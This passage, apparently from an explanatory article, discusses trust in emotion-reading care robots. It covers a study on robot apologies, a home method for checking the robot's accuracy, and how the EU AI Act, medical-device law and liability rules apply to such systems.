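|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Reporting a number | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 61.0 |

After the robot's apology, students regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first task and 38% in the second task, which is closer to an emotion report. All the students received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. But the robot had done nothing between the failure and the apology to show that it was accurate. Ratings of its warmth recovered most, but ratings of its competence also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s in the first task.

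An apology can therefore restore more trust than the robot's accuracy justifies, depending on its record. If the wife has checked 50 reports and found 45 right, one more mistake lowers the robot's accuracy only from 90% to 88%. If she was about to unplug it in annoyance, an apology might bring her trust closer to what the record supports. But if only five of the last ten reports were right, the same apology could persuade her to keep relying on reports that are no better than a coin toss.

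After one failure, 90% of the students would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63% would. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several of the pessimistic students wanted an explanation or immediate action rather than an apology. If the robot explained, "I mistook the television for his voice, for the third time this week," the wife would at least know when to be careful.

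A robot seldom finds out that it has misread a feeling, because feelings are harder to check than, say, a count of bricks. If it apologises whenever a patient's wife objects, it will also apologise for correct reports that don't match her husband's expression, which will encourage her to keep misreading him. It should wait for him to correct it, then add the mistake to a record that they can both see.

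### Checking the robot at home or on a ward

Families and wards can build such a record with a smaller version of the study that would compare the robot with relatives and clinicians:

1. A phone prompts the patient at random times, about four times a day, whether or not the robot has flagged anything.
2. He records how he feels and the robot stores its own reading, each without access to the other.
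3. Someone compares the two records afterwards. If the patient answered in his own words, that person first decides whether each answer describes distress, without seeing what the robot inferred.

The random timing is important because a wife who asks her husband only after a flag will learn how often flags are right, but won't discover the bad moments the robot missed. Blind scoring matters because "a bit tired" can look like distress to someone who knows the robot flagged it.

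Suppose two weeks of prompts produce 55 answers, and the husband was distressed in five of them. The robot flagged four of those five, and left 43 of the 50 calm moments unflagged. Its true specificity is probably between about 74% and 93%, which is precise enough to show whether false alarms will be a nuisance, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. After eight weeks, with 18 of 22 distressed moments flagged, the range for sensitivity would narrow to between about 61% and 93%. But four prompts a day for eight weeks is a lot to ask of an ill man, and the questions could affect his mood.

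If the robot states its confidence, the family can also check whether reports marked 80% were right about 80% of the time. They should repeat the check when the software or his medication changes, or when the illness further affects his face or speech. A short recheck can reveal a large fall in accuracy. A robot that is still right 85% of the time would get 12 or fewer of 20 readings right less than once in 100 rechecks. But a recheck of 20 readings could easily miss a fall from 85% to 75%.

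A ward can collect answers faster by testing many patients, but it should keep each patient's results separate. For patients who cannot answer, a nurse could complete an observation scale before seeing the robot's report, though that would measure only how well the robot and the nurse agree.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include facial images and voice recordings. A robot that reads the husband's face or tone of voice fits this definition. A robot that analyses only a transcript of his words, as the Tufts prototype does, may not. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that detects only pain does not count as an emotion recognition system.

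Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives therapeutic use as an example of the exception. The ban took effect in February 2025 and does not cover private homes. But a care home is a workplace, and a robot there may record nurses as well as residents. A manager who used the robot to score nurses' moods would struggle to claim a medical reason.

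Annex III of the Act classifies permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, state how accurate the system is and design it for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A family that buys a robot before the relevant date cannot assume that it meets these requirements.

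Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. This applies to a clinic or a care home, but the Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer. It therefore does not require the wife to tell visiting grandchildren that the robot is reading their voices, though she plainly should.

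Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the maker of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The experiments on doctors suggest that awareness is the weakest of these protections. A test of what users do with right and wrong reports would be much better evidence that oversight works than a paragraph in the manual, which a maker might use to try to meet the requirement.

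### Medical-device law and liability

Whether the robot is also a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. In the EU, software intended to monitor or help diagnose a disease is a medical device. If it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it usually belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

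American law also depends on intended use. Congress has exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A robot that reports to a spouse would not qualify, because a spouse is not a health professional. Nor does software that analyses medical images or certain signals. A separate exemption covers some products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle. A company that advertises a robot as detecting depression in Parkinson's disease would therefore probably need to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. A company that promised only to help families feel closer might not need to, even though the wife could rely on both robots in the same way.

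Responsibility for a wrong report depends on what went wrong and what harm followed. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products, which explicitly include software under a new EU directive. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. One wrong report would not prove a defect, because any such robot will sometimes be wrong. A family would have a stronger case if the manufacturer had advertised an accuracy that did not hold for masked faces, or had released an update that made the readings worse.

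Clinicians remain responsible for their own decisions. A doctor who changed a patient's medication after a single flag, without speaking to him, could face a negligence claim even if the robot was also defective. A care home could be liable if it ignored known faults or gave the alerts to untrained staff. In the United States, state negligence and product liability laws divide responsibility in broadly similar ways. An ordinary quarrel at home would rarely lead to compensation anywhere.

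The robot should log what it received, what it inferred and with what confidence, and what it displayed, along with any correction from the patient and any decision to override it. Without these records, it may be impossible to settle a dispute over whether the software misread the husband or someone misread the report. The log would also be a detailed history of his moods, so he needs to know who can open it and when they must delete it.
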